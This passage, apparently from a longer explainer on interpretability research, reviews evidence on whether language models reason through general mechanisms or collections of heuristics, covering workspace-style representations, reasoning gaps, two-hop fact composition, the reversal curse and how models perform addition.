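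A shared representation also doesn't show that a model has learned an algorithm. The step from Texas to Austin is probably just a lookup in a memorised list, since no rule predicts the names of capitals. The general part is how the model joins this lookup to earlier steps, because the same lookup works however the model arrived at Texas. As with the shift ciphers, how often the model joins the steps correctly matters more for reliability than what we call the mechanism.

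### The Dallas question in an open model

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated part of this work. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, on the Dallas question and 96 similar ones. It correctly answered only 25 of 46 questions about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Florida" for Tampa. The experiments used the questions it got right.

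Swapping the representation of the state at the position of the city's name made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. For cities outside the United States, swapping the country worked in 98% of pairs. The state was also readable at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there worked in at most 8% of the U.S. pairs. A concept can be readable where the model doesn't use it, so swaps are needed to show which copy affects the answer.

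For the foreign cities, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases at the last word of the prompt. This order suggests a shortcut, in which the model had memorised a link from city to capital. But the country swaps succeeded 98% of the time, and changing the country should have had little effect if the shortcut alone had produced the answers. The model may have both the shortcut and a route through the country, with the edited country overriding the shortcut, or the order in which words become readable may be a poor guide to the order of the computation.

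### What continues when the J-space is blocked

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks that do not need the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
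| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

All of these tasks depend on the language of the passage, but only the first four rely on the J-space. Line breaking gave a similar result. To break lines of text at the right width, the model must track the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing the J-space directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how many characters were in the line, numbers did appear, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65.

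They then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its results hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment and grammar. But with the strongest intervention, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. On analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding shift ciphers, it performed well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5.

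These results give each view some support. Multi-step questions depend on a common format that many tasks can use, as the general-mechanisms view predicts. A model made up only of separate associations would not need such a format. The routine work that continues without this format looks more like a collection of specialised circuits, which is closer to the heuristics view.

A specialised circuit can still apply broadly. One that only tracks line widths could still be right for every line, and a model that can continue almost any Spanish passage has something that covers a great many inputs. Whether these circuits are heuristics or algorithms depends on how they behave on unusual inputs, which the J-space experiments did not measure.

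Some information may also appear to lie outside the J-space only because the J-lens misses it. The J-lens only has directions for single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name. Zahedi and colleagues found that J-lens swaps on Gemma worked in 0% of one set of antonym questions and 1% of translations to French. Copying the whole internal state from a prompt with the new word worked in 80% and 88% of cases, respectively, so the internal state contained the information but the J-lens direction did not capture it.

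Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need it, but in the full experiment the model became much worse at open trivia questions, while its performance on multiple-choice questions was unaffected. For now, the distinction is more useful for explaining a model's failures than for predicting them.

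### The reservations of two neuroscientists

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired the experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They were well placed to judge the comparison with the brain, but they also had a stake in it because the result supports their theory.

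Their first reservation is about how contents enter the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden, all-or-none response, which they call ignition, and competing contents can keep one another out. They thought the paper had not fully established this for the J-space. After they raised the point, Anthropic added an experiment with inputs that mixed two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later layers settled sharply on one country or the other.

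They also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Further tests showed that many of the 25 were related words for a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. A capacity this small could make the model less reliable on problems that need several unrelated intermediate results at once.

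Dehaene and Naccache point to other differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated units; its directions use the same units that carry everything else. A transformer also lacks the loops that keep activity going in the brain without new input, although its successive layers and its own written output may partly make up for that. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events, but these two differences bear much more on whether it is conscious than on how it reasons. A network could share intermediate results among many tasks without being conscious, and Dehaene and Naccache's reservations don't undermine the results of the swap experiments.

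### The argument from capability

Many people find a simpler argument more persuasive than any of these experiments. They argue that language models now succeed at tasks too varied and difficult for any collection of narrow rules to explain. New mathematics is the strongest kind of example. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot have memorised the proof, and a loose set of associations seems unlikely to produce one, since one false step can ruin a proof.

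The argument rules out the crudest alternative, a table of stored answers. It also counts against any account in which errors build up quickly over many steps. But it is weak evidence about what happens inside the model. If the bag-of-heuristics account is right, a model could produce a new proof by combining simple rules in a new way. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on how the model found it. If a model makes many attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones, the two together could succeed even if the model's own method is unreliable. High scores have misled researchers before, as BERT's did on its standard inference test.

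Evidence that links capability to a mechanism is more useful than evidence of capability alone. Lindsey and colleagues found that features which respond to the same concept in different languages were more prevalent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. They also found that some of the features used for sums were also used in other contexts that required addition. The J-space swaps worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These comparisons involve only a few models, mostly from one company, but they fit the view that more capable models rely more on general mechanisms.

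The blocking experiment shows why a test score cannot replace such evidence. Sonnet 4.5 could barely answer two-step questions when its J-space was blocked, but its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions stayed nearly the same.

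## The view that single inferences are local and steps connect them

People and language models often do better on a problem when they work through it in steps, even though the steps add no new information about the world. This is partly because a model does more computation when it writes more before its answer. Prystawski and colleagues propose that steps also help by letting the model connect what it learned from different training documents, since most of these documents cover only a few closely related things.

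### A worked example

Suppose that A, B and C are events that either happen (1) or do not (0). A affects B and B affects C, but A has no other effect on C. The probabilities are:

- P(A = 1) = 0.5
- P(B = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 and P(B = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2
- P(C = 1 | B = 1) = 0.8 and P(C = 1 | B = 0) = 0.1

The training data often show A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If A has happened, how likely is C? A model that goes through B can answer from the links it knows:

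P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that answers immediately has no statistics on A and C together, but it has learned how often C happens overall. The same calculation for A = 0 gives 0.24, and A happens half the time, so the base rate of C is 0.485. A model that falls back on this base rate will output 0.485 whether or not A has happened.

Reasoning through B works here only because A affects C entirely through B. If A also affected C directly, the calculation would omit that effect, and the result could be wrong even though each step was right.

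### The reasoning gap

Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of getting such an estimate from a trained model. In direct prediction, the model gives the probability of the target variable immediately. In scaffolded generation, the researchers choose the intermediate variables, and the model fills in a value for each before giving the probability of the target. In free generation, the model generates both the intermediate variables and their values first.

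The model fills in different values from run to run, so the researchers average the scaffolded and free estimates over several runs. In the example, the model would write B = 1 in 90% of runs and then give C a probability of 0.8. In the other 10%, it would write B = 0 and give C a probability of 0.1. The average approaches 0.73, although no single run produces that number.

They then prove that steps help in a simple case. The variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and the training data contain only pairs of neighbours. The model q is the one that minimises

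R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

Here H(p, q) is the usual loss on the training data. H(u, q) is the same loss on sequences drawn completely at random, and it pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely. For two neighbours, the best q is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform probability 1/k, where k is the number of values a variable can take. For two variables that never appear together, only the random sequences matter, so direct prediction gives exactly 1/k. Chaining the links between neighbours gives, on average,

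λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × 1/k

with λ between 0 and 1. The squared bias, which is the squared error that remains after averaging over many runs, is therefore (1 − λ)² times that of direct prediction. It is smaller whenever direct prediction has any bias at all. Prystawski and colleagues call this difference the reasoning gap.

The proof also implies that the advantage shrinks with distance, because λ is a product with one factor for each link. If every factor is 0.9, λ is 0.81 after two links, and the squared bias is under 4% of direct prediction's. After ten links, λ is about 0.35, and the squared bias is 42% of direct prediction's.

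The theorem also requires that, for each value of a variable, the probabilities of that value given each possible value of the variable before it add up to 1. The worked example breaks this condition slightly, because 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1. Prystawski and colleagues say they could relax the condition for a model that falls back on base rates instead of uniform probabilities. Their trained models tended to do that, though the theorem does not explain why.

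### Training on neighbourhoods

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on less tidy data from Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. They generated 100 nets, each with 100 two-valued variables and 100 arrows, and kept ten in which some pairs of variables were strongly related despite having no arrow between them. They drew a million samples from each of these ten nets and trained a separate transformer with about 33 million parameters on each set of samples.

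Each sample listed the values of one variable and others near it in the net, with about a fifth missing at random. In each net, 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample, and the models had to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other. For comparison, the researchers trained some models on samples containing nearly all the variables, and others on neighbourhoods taken from the wrong net, so that variables appearing together were usually only weakly related.

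When models were trained on correctly local samples, free and scaffolded generation were both significantly more accurate than direct prediction. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra length. The models also found useful steps without being told which to use. In 70% of free runs, the variables they wrote captured all the influence of one member of the pair on the other, compared with 34% for models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods.

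Free generation gave no substantial benefit when the samples contained nearly all the variables. It also did not make up for training on the wrong neighbourhoods, because those models had learned no reliable links between variables to chain together. When two variables had appeared together in local samples, direct prediction was already almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004.

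Intermediate steps also made the estimates worse when the researchers used only one or two runs. The average beat direct prediction only with more than three. But a user who asks a question once gets only one chain of thought. One chain is enough to find the climate of France's capital, because the intermediate step has only one right answer, Paris. When the intermediate steps are uncertain, as in a medical diagnosis, a single chain may be less accurate than an immediate estimate.

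Training on local data was also more efficient. Free generation reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens of local training. A model trained on complete samples, including the test pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy by direct prediction, though it eventually did better.

These results are good evidence that local training data can cause a reasoning gap, but little evidence of how large the gap usually is. The researchers chose nets with strong relationships between distant variables, because otherwise the base rate would have been nearly right. The fallback to base rates was also far from complete. The direct estimates were close to the base rates after training on the wrong neighbourhoods (a mean squared difference of 0.022 to 0.029), but much further away after training on the right ones (about 0.115). The answer of 0.485 in the worked example is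 therefore an extreme case.

### When the whole input matters

The cycle task of Abbe and colleagues is hard for a different reason. To tell one ring of 2n points from two rings of n, a model must consider many links at once. A small ring needs n links to close, so any n − 1 links form only open paths, and these occur equally often in both kinds of graph. Even n links rarely help. With n = 12, there are 2,704,156 ways to choose 12 of the 24 links. Only 2 of these choices form a whole ring when there are two rings, and only 24 form an unbroken path too long for a small ring when there is one. Almost no simple rule is therefore even slightly better than guessing, so training has no small improvements to build on.

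Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, using 512 new graphs at each training step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model had still not learned the task for n = 7 after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million graphs, although each graph had only 14 links.

They also checked what the transformer that scored about 80% on random graphs had learned. Answering "unconnected" only when no link leaves the first marked point or none enters the second would score about 82% on those graphs. On new graphs where this rule was useless, the model always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even when connected pairs were only two links apart.

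### What is proved and what is conjectured

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have not proved either direction in general, but they have proved that training fails on one global task, a variant of the cycle task in which the input is either one ring of 3n points or three rings of n points.

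In this variant, the input consists of n blocks. Each block describes how three strands change places between one stage and the next, and the answer depends on whether all three strands end where they began. The transformer starts with random codes for the positions in its input, so it initially treats every order of the blocks alike, and the task would be equally hard to learn if the blocks were rearranged. But rearranging them changes the right answers so much that the different versions of the task have almost nothing in common, and any change to the parameters can help with only a few versions. Training on the real answers therefore has nearly the same effect as training on random ones, and the difference shrinks exponentially as n grows.

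The proof assumes a transformer that starts from random parameters and can process its input in both directions. Chatbots process text from left to right and have already been trained on a huge amount of it, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

The cycle task result also concerns what a transformer can learn, not what it can compute with the right parameters. A transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether two points in a graph are connected. With a fixed number of layers, it probably cannot do this for arbitrarily large graphs, though that depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory. Failure to learn the cycle task is therefore not evidence that the network cannot implement a suitable algorithm.

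Adding easier examples to the training data can help a model learn a hard task. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of cycle tasks from n = 2 to n = 7, it began to do better than guessing on n = 7 within 30,000 training steps. This is consistent with the conjecture, because the easy examples lower the globality degree of the mixture. Ordinary text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so the barrier may be less severe for large language models than for networks trained on a single hard task.

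### Which written steps help

A scratchpad is space in which a model can write intermediate results. Whether it helps with a global task depends on how the model learns to use it:

| Scratchpad | What training provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Space to write, with feedback only on the final answer | Proved to fail on the three-ring task and conjectured to fail on other global tasks |
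| Educated | Correct intermediate steps to imitate | Makes the cycle task easy to learn, but failed when the test required more steps than training |
| Inductive | Correct steps, each produced from only the question and the step before | Also worked when the test required more steps |

In the cycle task, the educated scratchpad starts at one marked point and follows links one at a time until it reaches the other marked point or returns to the start. Each step requires only the next link, which reduces the globality degree to 3 however large the graph is.

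Abbe and colleagues trained a model to do this on graphs of 24 points in which the walk took six steps. The model soon solved new graphs of that kind perfectly, but it failed when the walk took twelve steps, even though the graphs were no larger. At each step it had access to everything it had written, so it could learn patterns that depended on the length of the walk. Its written steps looked like an algorithm, but it had not learned to repeat them as many times as the walk required.

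The inductive scratchpad removes this opportunity by hiding all but the latest step. With it, models trained to tell whether a string of up to 30 bits has an even number of ones could do so for 50 to 55 bits. On addition problems, models went from 10 digits in training to 18 in the test, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural format that padded the numbers with random characters. But the researchers had to work out suitable steps for every task themselves, so their results show that a model can learn to repeat a step reliably but don't show that it can discover which step to repeat.

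The negative result for agnostic scratchpads may not apply to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, because these models have already been trained on many worked solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether they face the same barrier.

Abbe and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a global task. They gave the models facts such as "Omar is taller than Sara" in random order and asked them to compare two people who did not appear together in any fact. GPT-3.5 hardly did better than guessing, even with five people. GPT-4 did much better and often wrote out the order of heights before answering. When it was told to answer only yes or no, its accuracy was close to chance on all but the smallest problems.

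### Facts learned in one direction

Language models can also fail to connect facts they have learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that no model could already know the answers. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on sentences in this order, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

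The difficulty here is more basic than in the question about France. A chain of thought can connect two inferences that the model can already make, but here the model cannot get from the film to its director. It could only guess names and check each one by going from the director to the film, which is the direction it knows.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on both ordinary text and a reversed copy that kept names intact, and performance on reversal tasks improved greatly.

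The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. GLM learns by filling in gaps in text, whereas Llama learns only to predict what comes next. A change to Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 points. The reversal curse therefore comes from a common way of training, not from a limit on what neural networks can represent.

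### Facts from separate documents

"Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question. It requires two facts joined by a bridge entity, John Lennon, whom the question does not name. Press and colleagues found that models often answered questions about each fact correctly but still got the combined question wrong, and called this the compositionality gap. Correct answers to two-hop questions are hard to interpret because they may have appeared directly in the model's training data.

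Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem with invented facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models on 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

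All four models recalled the individual facts, and they did well on the test when they wrote the intermediate name before answering. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, even the right answer was only about as probable as an answer to a different question.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain this. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it finds Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But about half the pairs of facts should be in the right order by chance, which would give an accuracy of around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and accuracy still did not rise. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity partway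 through the computation did not help either.

Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt helped Llama 3 8B answer some of the questions without writing steps. Prystawski and colleagues would predict this, since the relevant facts appeared together.

Another experiment is harder to fit into their account. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The person and the creator had never appeared together, yet the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it should have answered roughly 64% correctly if it could always combine them. A single pass through a model can therefore join facts from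 separate sources, as the Dallas circuit also shows, but it often fails to.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents a name differently when it is about to write it and when it has just read it. The model produces Hay as an output when it looks up Russ's spouse, but needs Hay as an input to look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name solves this because the model then reads it back. This explanation fits the failures with invented facts, but does not explain why having one real fact helps.

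Long training can also teach a model to combine facts. Wang and colleagues, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), trained a small transformer on artificial facts until it grokked two-hop questions. According to Balesni and colleagues, the resulting circuits did not work on examples outside the training distribution. The result also depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts in the training data, and ordinary text may not have a suitable ratio.

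### Newer tests

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested something close to the explanation that Balesni and colleagues proposed. They asked two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, both got almost none of them right. Zhang and Chen then built three looped models that turn the bridge entity back into an input token between the first and second loops. Two of the three answered almost perfectly, which supports the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters.

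That success came from training only on the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained the models to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then fell. The models retained both facts but could no longer use the second one after the first. This shows that an architecture able to combine facts may not keep doing so under ordinary training. Because the experiment used an artificial set of facts, it does not measure how often this happens in large models.

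Having both facts in the prompt makes the task easier, but models can still fail at it. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained irrelevant premises. They trained a three-layer transformer on such problems, and it guessed for a long time before its accuracy suddenly reached 100%. The network could thus learn to ignore the irrelevant premises, but its early performance gave little sign that it would.

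*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a still simpler test. The prompt lists three people's birth years and who else was born in the same year as each of them, and the model must give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text, were right only about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. These research models had much less training than commercial ones, so the result is evidence about how late in training the ability appears, not about the best current systems.

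*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports more success with Gemma-2-27B, a larger open model from Google. The prompt contained pairs of things connected by an unnamed bridge entity, and the model had to complete the last pair. The model needed more examples than for one-step puzzles but achieved high accuracy after 20. Measurements inside the model suggested that it found the bridge entity before the answer.

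The weakness matters most when a model has to answer from knowledge that only a few documents contain. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions an organisation that continually fine-tunes a model on its internal documents to support its employees. Suppose one document names a project's leader and another gives that person's office. The model might answer correctly about either fact alone but fail when an employee asks where the project's leader works. It would be more likely to answer correctly if it could write the leader's name first or if both documents were in the prompt.

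## Do language models add numbers by heuristics or by an algorithm?

Adding two whole numbers is a good test of the rival views, because people know an algorithm for it and researchers can check a model on every problem in a given range. Several groups have reached different conclusions about the mechanism, sometimes after studying the same model. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the earlier studies into those that find an algorithm and those that find a "bag of heuristics". In the main experiments, the model answers immediately, without writing any steps.

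### From 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B and repeated their main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to about 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the answer is a single token. With numbers from 0 to 300, the model got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right.

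The researchers measured the effect of patching each component as

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the problem the patch comes from (38, for 21 + 17), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3, the two terms are 4 and 2, and the effect is 3.

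Only a few attention heads had a large effect. One copies the first number to the end of the prompt, another the operator, and a third the second number. Before these heads act, the first MLP adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers over 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. The MLPs in the second half of the model then process the combined information at the last position. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

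This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. Addition scored 0.97 with six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. In each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. For each operation, about 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation. The researchers found and tested the circuit on problems that the model gets right, so these scores describe how it produces correct answers.

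### Sorting neurons into rules

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity for every pair of numbers and checked which answers it promotes. Most of the plots showed patterns that a person can recognise:

| Type of rule | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | a subtraction result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | a subtraction result divisible by 8 |
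| Digit pattern | certain digits have certain values | a sum ending in 64 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | in subtraction, promotes the answer 0 |
| Several results | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | promotes 4, 5 and 7 |

A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

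Each rule adds only a little to the logit of the right answer, but several together can single it out. Suppose one rule supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results ending in 8, and a third supports results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Both of the first two rules support 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 also satisfies the third.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these rules by switching off neurons. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that type fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and generally by less on other problems. Other rules still supported the answer, so accuracy did not collapse. In a second experiment, they predicted which neurons mattered for a problem using only its numbers and its answer. Switching off those neurons hurt accuracy much more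 than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply to the problem.

These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter in the cases their labels describe, but weaker evidence that the rules are independent of one another, as the word "bag" implies. The parts of a single coordinated procedure could also pass both tests.

The researchers also used snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training to check whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. At every stage they examined, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules present at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed at each earlier stage. The researchers found nothing like the late switch to a general circuit seen in the small network that learned clock arithmetic. But Pythia-6.9B only ever got 30% of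 these additions right, so it may be a poor model in which to look for such a switch.

### Why some answers are wrong

When Llama3-8B gets an addition problem wrong, the cause may be that the rules that apply support the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that the rules' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones. More rules applied to the wrong ones on average, which is evidence against the errors coming from too few applicable rules.

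The difference and the sample were both small. The result is also close to what anyone would expect without knowing the mechanism, because a model gives the answer with the highest logit. When it fails, the right answer must have had less support than some other number. The comparison doesn't show why the right answer had weak support on those problems.

### Numbers on circles

A neuron can detect subtraction results from 150 to 180 by weighting the first number positively and the second negatively, because those results form a single range. Results divisible by 8 occur at every eighth number instead, so a neuron that detects them needs an input in which the model has already represented something like a remainder.

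Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a representation with this property in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded its internal values after the first layer. Parts of the representation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, another part rose steadily. They therefore modelled each number a by nine quantities:

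a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair puts the number on a circle that takes T steps to go round. The steadily rising part stretches the circles into a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees and the position gives the last digit. To add 36 and 59:

- 36 is six steps past a multiple of 10, at 216 degrees.
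- 59 is nine steps past a multiple of 10, at 324 degrees.
- The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 degrees after removing a full turn.
- 180 degrees is five steps, so the sum ends in 5.

On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. This circle would be enough on its own if the model could place numbers on it precisely, but 94 and 96 are very close to 95. On the circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees from 95, and on the circle of period 2 they are on the opposite side.

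Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line would need even more precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and found an almost perfect match, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be exact). Yet adding with that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

### Testing the helix

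Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, because a good fit alone does not show that it does. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's representation with one built from the helix for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 at the best layer. Restoring the complete representation of the right number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial with a similar number of terms raised it by 3.09. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, the effect disappeared. Removing the helix from the representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

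They then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The inputs to the important neurons varied periodically with a, b and a + b, with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

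The researchers could see helices for 36 and 59 go in and a helix for 95 come out, but they could not isolate the rotation that combines the angles. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identity as the network that learned clock arithmetic. But other procedures can produce the same output, including the "Pizza" algorithm, which earlier work found in small networks.

The sum helix also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so that model may use another method as well. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a summary of the same size that assumed no shape.

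Periodic representations do not prove that a model uses an algorithm either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in language models generally, but models with similar-looking representations can differ fundamentally in their functional structure. In models trained only on addition, the way the tokenizer split numbers determined whether the periodic structure appeared. The causal tests on GPT-J are therefore much more important than the periodic representations.

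### One adder for sums, months and hours

If a model has a general way of adding, it should be able to use it for problems that do not look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle of 12 months, although it represents months that way when it reads their names.

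The evidence comes from swapping small parts of the residual stream between prompts. A search procedure looks for a few directions that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. If it finds the right ones, copying their values from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. For months, weekdays and hours, swapping the inputs this way worked more than 95% of the time just before the layer 18 MLP, at the last position. Immediately after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer began to work almost every time. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

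Swaps between different tasks are more convincing, because a search procedure trained to make swaps work can be expected to find some that do. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into unrelated questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right, and for all three kinds of question it worked at least 40% of the time. They also copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of such cases, the model gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

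Circles would explain why 114 occasionally appears in place of 14. All the periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months, because those sums are always small.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on problems where both numbers were large. The 28 included every neuron important for months and weekdays, and all but one of those important for hours.

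*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a plainer account of the same work from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers are based. It explains this sharing by the model's limited number of parameters, which makes training favour reuse. The same reasoning is the argument for general mechanisms, and this sharing is one of the better examples of it in a model trained on ordinary text.

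In the steering experiments, Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal position on all the relevant circles to a new sum. The answers changed accordingly, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete." The study also covers only forward addition in one model, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons count backward, for example to find the month four months before July.

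A shared adder does not make the final answer reliable. For offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of month questions right, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. When asked for twenty months after October, it gave the wrong month. Yet copying its internal result into an ordinary sum could produce the correct total, 30 (10 + 20). The correct total appeared in 63% of such tests on month questions the model got wrong. Many of the errors therefore happened after the addition, when the model had to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works. It may not be a general procedure, since the same model did surprisingly badly when they asked it directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

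### What Claude does and what it says

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that looks different. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit exactly. The model then combines the two results.

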